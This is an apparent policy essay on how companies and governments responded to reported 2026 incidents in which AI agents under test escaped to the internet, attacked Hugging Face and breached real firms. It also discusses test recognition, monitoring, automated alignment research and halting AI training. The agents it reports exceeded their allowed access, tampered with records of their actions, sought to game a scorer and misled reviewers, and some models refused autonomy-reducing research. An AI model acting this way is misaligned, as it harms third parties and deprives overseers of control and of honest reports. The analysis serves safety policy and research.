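OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. To see their full ability, it had switched off the safeguards it applies to public products, and it had cut the tests off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents on a shared server. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed this kind of behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a failure of the same server in early July did not grasp its significance. They rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the agents' message board, and restarted the tests, but the agents had a new board by 8 July.

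The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that had used the board and about 700 that joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. An alert at OpenAI flagged odd activity on 19 July. OpenAI staff traced the attack to their own agents on 20 July, and the company said so publicly on 21 July.

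It took only four days to find the cause after Hugging Face's announcement, but OpenAI had held the first clues for about eight weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several of them, and OpenAI agrees that it should have responded earlier. It already had a system for monitoring what models write as they reason, but had not been running any such monitor on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

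Explaining the agents' behaviour took longer. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were looking for test answers that Hugging Face might hold. METR and Redwood found in August that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so they could pass off their cheating as honest work. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for that kind of cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

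This was misalignment, though the agents' aim was narrow. OpenAI blames both training that had rewarded cheating and tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

The agents also tampered with records of their own actions, but investigators could still trace what happened by reading the agents' reasoning. The attack therefore resembles the useful case in which a system tries to deceive people before it can succeed. Later models' reasoning may reveal less. Anthropic discovered this spring that it had accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

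Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, and it has not published the instructions it gave the agents. But it shared about 1,300 transcripts, and the outside report corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began its search of 141,006 past test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three breaches, the earliest from April. It notified the victims on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything, so the breaches might have stayed hidden for much longer without OpenAI's announcement.

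A contractor's test environment had internet access by mistake, so Anthropic's models could reach real systems without breaking out. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access and asked them to break into a fictional company. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A newer, unreleased model also broke into a company, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign but warned that three uncontrolled cases cannot show that newer models behave better.

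In July the company called the breaches closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also listed two alignment problems: the models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not alerted it to misalignment this severe. The later account is more believable because companies have an incentive to describe such failures as accidents.

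More cases followed. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

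These numbers suggest that the attack on Hugging Face was an extreme example of a fairly ordinary problem. They do not show that such behaviour became more common in the summer. Companies started looking much harder in July, which would have raised the count of known cases anyway, as expanded testing did for COVID-19.

### Who did what

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Step | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
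| 23 July | Anthropic | Stops its cybersecurity tests | No; tests running again by 31 August |
| July and August | OpenAI | Pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest run | No; largest run restarted on 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Pauses its riskier training for several weeks | No; mostly over by 31 August |
| By 19 August | Leaders and staff of AI companies | Sign the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No |
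| 12 September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Publishes an essay calling for a slower pace | No, though Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators |
| September | OpenAI | Pauses training of its most capable models | No; training resumed on 1 October |
| September | OpenAI | Shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No |
| 23 and 24 September | Members of Congress | Introduce bills to ban superintelligence | Only if Congress passes them |
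| 25 September | US and Chinese governments | Agree to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Only to talk |
| 29 September | President Trump and six chief executives | Sign the White House Accord | No |
| November | House members of both parties | Launch a caucus on AI safety | No |

### The pauses

In its first pause, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using the internet in its research clusters, then checked each project before letting it resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the newest models it meant to release. It extended its monitoring to much more of its research, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work. When the system raises its most serious kind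 of alert, staff have 30 minutes to rule out a real problem, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the delay: the attack, and evidence that Astra, its next model, had dangerous hacking abilities. So some of the delay might have happened without the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public example of a leading company slowing a model because of concerns about its hacking abilities. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk and said it would release the model soon, with tighter limits on its hacking abilities.

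OpenAI had some evidence that the training had helped. In its tests imitating the Hugging Face attack, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. But a model can learn to avoid one famous mistake without learning to avoid similar ones, or it may recognise that it is being tested.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later METR and Redwood published a review from earlier in the year that had found more weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of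 an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

In late September, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in tests. Giving up a release costs a company more than delaying one, so this was probably the strongest step any company took in 2026, though OpenAI could still reverse it without anyone else's approval.

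Anthropic was less open about its own pause. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the sort of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after the incidents, making it the second leading company to reveal a pause (Nolan, 2026). By then most of that training had resumed. Because outsiders learned of the pause only as it was ending, they could hardly judge whether it was long enough.

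Both companies now say that they want the whole industry to slow down when safety requires it. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, and a shared rule would reduce that disadvantage. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this as soon as possible. It specifies "lawful" because competitors who privately agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. Even if all the companies are sincere, they probably need a government to make this work.

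### Congress and the election

On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Trump's Executive Order 14409 had ruled out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a model.

Congress had plenty of proposals ready when the policy window opened, as Kingdon's rule requires, but no agreement on which to pass. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators of both parties were preparing a safety bill. Days later, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on an AI bill of their own, according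 to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The strictest bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version, which would halt work on any system trained with more than about 10²⁵ calculations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. It would also ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that surpasses people in most fields. Someone who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both versions went to committees, and neither has become law.

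The White House Accord was much more modest. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump on 29 September. It provides for internal and external safety audits, but WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* points out that it is voluntary. A company that ignored a bad audit would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the president, but no legal penalty. The accord left room for later regulation, a small concession from Trump, who prefers "self-policing".

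Democrats then took control of Congress in the November elections, winning at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports. The question combined AI with data centres, which can raise electricity bills, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The poll therefore doesn't show how many voters wanted action on AI itself, or how many were thinking about agents that escape from their tests.

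In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But unease had been growing for years. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI, up from 37 per cent in 2021. The two surveys used different questions, so comparing them does not show how much the incidents added to this unease.

The measures that advanced furthest after the election dealt with other problems. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. After a scandal over Nvidia's sales to China, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in early December, but mainly about that scandal. Such questions are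 easier to handle through ordinary politics because lawmakers already know how to limit exports or divide the cost of a power line.

A safety law in 2027 is possible but will be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lawmakers also disagree about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require more incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

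Congress has not settled who should handle AI. Some incoming committee leaders opposed a special House panel on AI because it would take away part of their jurisdiction. The new safety caucus, which has more than two dozen members, plans to investigate serious AI failures quickly and advise other members of Congress. But a caucus is an informal group and cannot order a company to do anything.

Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about a federal law than she had been a year earlier. She said the public was paying more attention and several states had begun passing their own laws.

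### What would have happened anyway

Several of the year's AI measures, including the most clearly binding ones, were under way before the agents reached Hugging Face in the July attack. Illinois had already signed a law on AI audits, and Obernolte had introduced a bill on the safety of advanced models in June. The European Union gained powers in August to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI, on a date it had set two years earlier. A Federal Trade Commission inquiry into leading AI companies became public in September but had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

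The same is true of some work inside the companies. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions in its account of the response that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Anthropic's own post dates that effort to early April, when the company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them.

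So Anthropic had been acting on forecasts and small signs of trouble, something governments failed to do before the pandemic. Yet the earliest of its three breaches happened in the same month. Its improved controls did not cover tests run by outside contractors.

Other changes went in the opposite direction. In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It paused some training in August anyway, so a company can pause without a written promise. But a promise would have given outsiders a standard for judging the pause. Without one, Anthropic decided what to stop, for how long, and when it was safe to resume.

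### Was this a fast response?

Supporters of the hopeful reading can point to how little harm it took to prompt action. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, a rival had searched its own records and published the results. OpenAI announced a pause in training within four weeks, and within ten weeks a president who opposed regulation had signed an accord with the heads of six companies. Britain, by contrast, had a minor encounter with SARS but did not build a tracing system it could expand. By that standard, the companies responded well to a near miss, and public concern was at least as strong as Barnett had forecast.

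A sceptic would say that almost every response to the incidents was brief or voluntary. In August Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping", and by October both had resumed most of the work they had paused. If the time horizons of AI models kept doubling every four months, they more than doubled between OpenAI's disclosure in July and early December. The companies improved their safeguards over that period, but they were also training systems that would be harder to contain.

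The sceptics are right that this was not yet a mobilization. By early December, about as much time had passed since OpenAI's disclosure as between the Wuhan notice and the launch of Operation Warp Speed, but the American government had not committed money or legal authority on anything like that scale. The comparison is harsh, because COVID-19 had killed more than 80,000 Americans by the time Trump launched the vaccine programme, and nothing in 2026 gave politicians a similar reason to act.

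The years after SARS are a fairer comparison for 2026, because that small outbreak gave countries a chance to prepare for a large one. Taiwan used the chance to set up a command centre. The United States has so far set up nothing like it for AI, though the new Congress will have an opportunity to do so from January.

How worrying that is depends on whether there will be more warnings. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, agreed on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but added that it "might be the last one we get". Governments can learn from another warning, as South Korea did from MERS. But if this was the last one, the steps taken in 2026 and 2027 are most of the preparation there will be, and so far the companies can undo nearly all of their own steps whenever they choose.

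## If governments did mobilize against AI risk, what could they do quickly?

A government that declared an AI emergency could tighten controls on existing systems within weeks. With some preparation, it could also stop the largest training runs. But it probably could not pay for a way to make far more capable systems safe and expect it by a set date, because nobody yet knows what that would require. The main reason to doubt this last judgment is that AI systems have begun to do some of the safety research.

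### Is there anything to order?

People who want more powerful AI and people who want safer AI both cite past crash programmes. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye asked the government to set goals and coordinate computing power so that, within a year, AI could do ten years' worth of AI research in a single year. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that a US government commission called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. A government alarmed by AI might therefore mobilize to get it first. By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposed bringing company leaders together to share their plans in confidence, and building highly secure government data centres.

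If a government did choose safety and its leaders accepted the threat, AI risk would meet three of the five conditions in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, those on importance, urgency and coordination. It would probably also meet the condition that the market is not enough. Companies have a reason to fix everyday faults, because customers will pay for an assistant that does not lie to them. But customers will pay much less to reduce the risk of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

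The goal must be well defined, which is difficult for AI alignment. In June 2020 the FDA told companies that a COVID-19 vaccine should prevent disease, or make it milder, in at least half of the people who received it. Companies could design a trial around that number, and governments could write a contract for the product. No regulator has a similar number for an aligned AI system. D'Souza and colleagues point out that without a detailed description of the product, a government may be unable to pay only for success. It would then have to pay for attempts and guess which were promising.

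The science is also immature. The Institute for Progress' *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023) recommends the approach only for requests that are explicit, narrow and achievable without a major scientific breakthrough. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that understanding, testing and securing the most advanced AI models will all take breakthroughs. Alignment researchers also lack a theory that predicts which aims a training method will produce, so their position is more like that of HIV researchers than that of the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1942.

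"AI safety" covers several tasks, however, and some of them are much closer to ready. The table gives a rough judgment of each.

| Task | How people could check success | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Contain and monitor AI agents | Testers try to break out or evade the monitors | Outside checks at every leading company |
| Protect models from theft | Testers try to steal them | Government help against foreign spies |
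| Stop large training runs | Inspectors check what the chips are doing | Legal authority and reliable inspection |
| Correct known kinds of misbehaviour | Models score better on tests | Proof that good scores carry over to real use |
| Align systems more capable than people | No agreed method | Basic science |

Money and authority could speed up the first three tasks, as they did for factories in 2020. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that, without state help, companies may be unable to stop determined foreign governments from stealing their models. The last two tasks depend on whether safety tests are trustworthy.

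### Why a safety test is harder to trust than a vaccine trial

Unlike a virus, an AI model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves as often as it does in real tasks. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will measure a tenth of its true rate of misbehaviour. If it recognises every test, it will pass them all, and running more tests will not reveal the problem.

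Models are already fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of both and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the big American developers in the study beat its predecessors. These scores measure what models can do when asked, and models may not make the same distinction unprompted while working on a task.

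More realistic tests help up to a point. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Models could barely distinguish it from the real tool during ordinary programming tasks, but they could still recognize a test when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research. A closer imitation may not fix this, because such chances are rare in ordinary work and are themselves evidence of a test.

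Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one team that found little effect and another that found it made a model refuse more requests. In a 2025 study of models trained not to scheme, thinking about being tested made the models less likely to act covertly, so some of the training's apparent benefit may have come from spotting tests.

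In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, one model acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous tasks when it suspected a test and in 39 per cent when it did not. This difference does not prove that suspicion made the model safer, and suspicion can also make a model less safe. In one task, a model that suspected a test considered refusing to pour a liquid, but poured it after guessing that the testers wanted it to.

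This uncertainty already limits what outsiders can say about a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Scheming research*. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator, probably Apollo, that declined because the model seemed to recognise the test. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the same model and warned that test recognition might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

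Testers may be able to stop a model from behaving differently in tests by altering its internal activity. In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to behave differently when tested, so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. A regulator could require this kind of check, but only if companies gave it access to the model's internals. The method would also have to work on models that learned to recognise tests without being deliberately trained to.

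Even if a model never recognised that it was being tested, it would be hard to show that it was safe. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The true rate could still be 1 in 400, which would be excellent for a vaccine but dangerous for an AI agent if each failure were an attempt to escape.

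### Can AI do the safety research?

Anthropic has published the best evidence so far that alignment research could go much faster. In April 2026 it asked nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, to train a strong model using only a weak model as its teacher, which stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's best possible performance in seven days. The agents closed 97 per cent in five more days, for about $18,000. But the agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its own production models.

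A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to tricks that get around a model's safeguards. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the model.

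The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model whose score rose from 40 to 85 out of 100 would have closed 75 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to improve the model on several tests at once, and a method that failed to do so on even one test scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

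The agents improved the models on all ten faults, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, models treated with these methods did better than untreated models in almost every case.

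Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to come up with ideas on seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour per agent, a full run of five agents cost at most about $960, not counting the chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

The comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human proposals closed 20 per cent on average, but the agents' best method was only about 20 per cent better than the best human one.

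The most relevant trial for a late response had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for Anthropic's full procedure. If the result holds up, developers could repeat much of that work in days. However, Sonnet 5 chose its method using the same kind of simulated conversation that produced the final score, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

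### Does this break the rule about new science?

The August study mostly fits D'Souza and colleagues' rule that crash programmes rarely generate new science. The agents searched quickly through existing ideas. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of one published technique, and for power-seeking, 95 per cent came from one family. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods, the agents did produce them, but in the simulated conversations the new method worked much better for power-seeking and worse for sycophancy.

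AI labour could still speed up new science indirectly. *Alignment is not solved*, from the blog of the alignment researcher Jan Leike, argues that automating the engineering would let people get far more done even if they still had to choose the research questions. If engineering takes a share *s* of the time and AI makes it almost instant, research goes about 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. With *s* at 80 per cent, ten years of research would take about two, which is still too slow for a response that had to finish in eleven months.

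The faster method also depends on measurable results. The agents could try so many ideas because each trial took half an hour and produced a number. Some faults may appear only when a system works by itself for days, and others may have no test at all. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The same AI labour will be available for both, and a company in a race has more reason to use it for capability.

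### What if the helpers are untrustworthy?

In an emergency, governments would probably have to rely on the kind of AI system they were worried about. Souly and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no case of it. They warned that their tests could miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident of escaping notice.

In testing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research, especially research that would reduce a model's autonomy. Open refusal is much safer than secret sabotage, but it would be awkward to discover in the middle of a crisis.

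Cheating is also common enough to matter. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. The monitor that caught the cheating was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots. It also relied on agents writing down their intentions, which later models may not do.

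Honest mistakes could be as dangerous as sabotage. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe could fail even if no system tries to sabotage it. Developers train AI systems that do research to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that people cannot see. In most sciences somebody finds the mistake later, but here developers could release a dangerous system before anyone does.

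They worry especially about combining evidence. Suppose five studies all conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five mislead is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same model ran all five, so that a mistake in one would appear in all of them, the chance is 1 in 5. Operation Warp Speed ran a similar risk, because its six vaccines all targeted the same protein and might all have failed together.

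The errors can also build up over generations. If each safety assessment has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is only 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰).

Governments could reduce these risks by having rival companies' models check each other's work, and by limiting AI researchers to tasks whose results people can verify. They would then get faster engineering and better tests, but people would still need to decide whether the evidence as a whole was good enough.

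### Stopping development

If researchers cannot produce a solution in time, governments could try to give them longer by halting the training of more capable models. This would be the counterpart of a lockdown, but less disruptive in one respect, because people could keep using the AI they already had.

Halting AI development would create different incentives from developing vaccines. A vaccine maker that succeeded in 2020 could sell its product regardless of what its rivals did. An AI developer that stops alone may believe it is only giving the lead to a less careful rival, and even under a shared halt, each company has a reason to cheat.

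In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods that depend on the best effort from those that depend on the weakest. One good vaccine was enough to protect many countries, so the failures of Merck and CureVac did little harm. But if any one AI developer could release a catastrophic system, all of them have to be safe, which is harder to achieve than one good vaccine. If six developers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all six would avoid it would be 53 per cent (0.9⁶). Safety research is more like a vaccine, since one team's discovery can help everyone, but only if every developer uses it.

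To check that a halt is being followed, inspectors would need to know where large numbers of AI chips are and what they are being used for. Finding the chips is easier, because few companies make the most advanced ones and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Telling whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one is harder, especially since some kinds of training consist largely of running the model and rewarding good results. Inspectors would also have to check this without seeing trade or military secrets.

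Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) treat verification as something governments still have to develop. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, they propose that the government and industry work together on prototypes and build a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify. They also want intelligence agencies to find ways of monitoring computing power without the other side's cooperation.

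The United States could make the leading American companies halt if Congress passed a law. It also has influence abroad because it and its allies control much of the equipment for making advanced chips. It could not make China stop, so a lasting halt would need an agreement. The institute suggests using the dialogue between the two governments to prepare verification methods, which would be useful even if neither was yet willing to stop.

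A limit on computing power would also weaken over time as researchers found more efficient methods. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a government set a limit, developers could stay within it and build a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computing power. A halt might slow such discoveries, since researchers need chips for experiments, but the government would probably still have to keep lowering the limit. Companies might also stockpile chips and advance very quickly once the halt ended.

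Political support might run out before then. D'Souza and colleagues note that emergency efforts depend on exceptions people will accept only for a short time. When the Second World War ended, the office that had coordinated American military research could not keep its staff. A halt of a few months seems feasible if both governments are frightened, but a halt of many years would need permanent institutions and continued public support even as no disaster occurred.

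A narrower rule might last longer. Fist and colleagues interpret the industry letter's call to "pace" AI as a rule that would apply only if automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk. Companies would then move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. Progress might still be faster than it is today. Companies would have less reason to resist such a rule, but someone would have to check how they were using the chips in their own data centres.

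### What could be ready beforehand

The easiest preparation is to make sure that governments learn about problems. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had the first clues roughly eight weeks before anyone outside the company did. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a republished version of the institute's report, points out that companies do not have to disclose most information about how they automate their research. A law could require them to report serious incidents within days, including those during internal tests, and protect employees who report what their company leaves out.

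Governments could also decide in advance what would make them act. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposes that developers commit to specific safeguards if their models gain certain abilities. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that users couldn't easily get that help. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on the rule. The argument over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold shows why an outside body should do the measuring. A company can also drop a voluntary promise just when it becomes hard to keep.

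The next step is an emergency plan. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three dangers: an AI system escaping control, a foreign power stealing a model, and users getting past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Each would involve different agencies and first steps. For an escaped system, a plan might name the official who can order a data centre to shut down, list the companies to call and explain how to preserve the evidence. Officials would then have to practise the plan and fix the problems they found. Britain failed to fix the problems it found in Cygnus.

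All of these measures require people who understand the technology. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, argues that the government struggles to compete with industry for them because pay is low, hiring is slow and rules make recruits sell their investments. He proposes a part-time reserve of technical experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls for a centre that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives soon or much later.

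The Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing AI testing body. That is less than 1 per cent of what the government had committed to Operation Warp Speed by the end of 2020. The center's staff would already know the companies, as BARDA's did before the pandemic, and could start work on the first day of a mobilization. The center could also pay for alignment research while a crash programme would still be premature.

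### Hurried rules and concentrated power

Emergency measures can do lasting harm. Officials may ban what is easiest to see, such as new data centres, and leave the most dangerous research unrestricted. A compulsory test that a deceptive system can recognise would be worse than no test if it led people to trust the system.

The Institute for Progress expects that if serious harm occurs, the public will demand action whether or not anyone has a good plan. Those who want to prepare can argue that this is a reason to write the rules early. The institute favours measures that target serious and irreversible harms and would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be small. Incident reporting and better security easily meet that standard. A standing power to halt all advanced AI training is harder to justify on those grounds, because a government could use it by mistake.

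Critics also fear that an emergency response could give too much power to whoever controls AI. A single national project would end the race between American companies, but the few people running it might gain an enormous advantage over everyone else. Governments have misused emergencies before. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree without setting an end date.

Doing nothing has a similar risk, since a company that automates its own research could also gain a great deal of power, with fewer checks than an elected government. Emergency powers can also have limits. Britain's Coronavirus Act, for example, let members of the House of Commons vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. An AI law could expire unless legislators renewed it, let courts review each order to halt an AI system, and keep the power to issue those orders separate from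 any right to use the system. Legislators would find it much easier to agree on such limits before an emergency, while nobody knows who will be in office when one comes.
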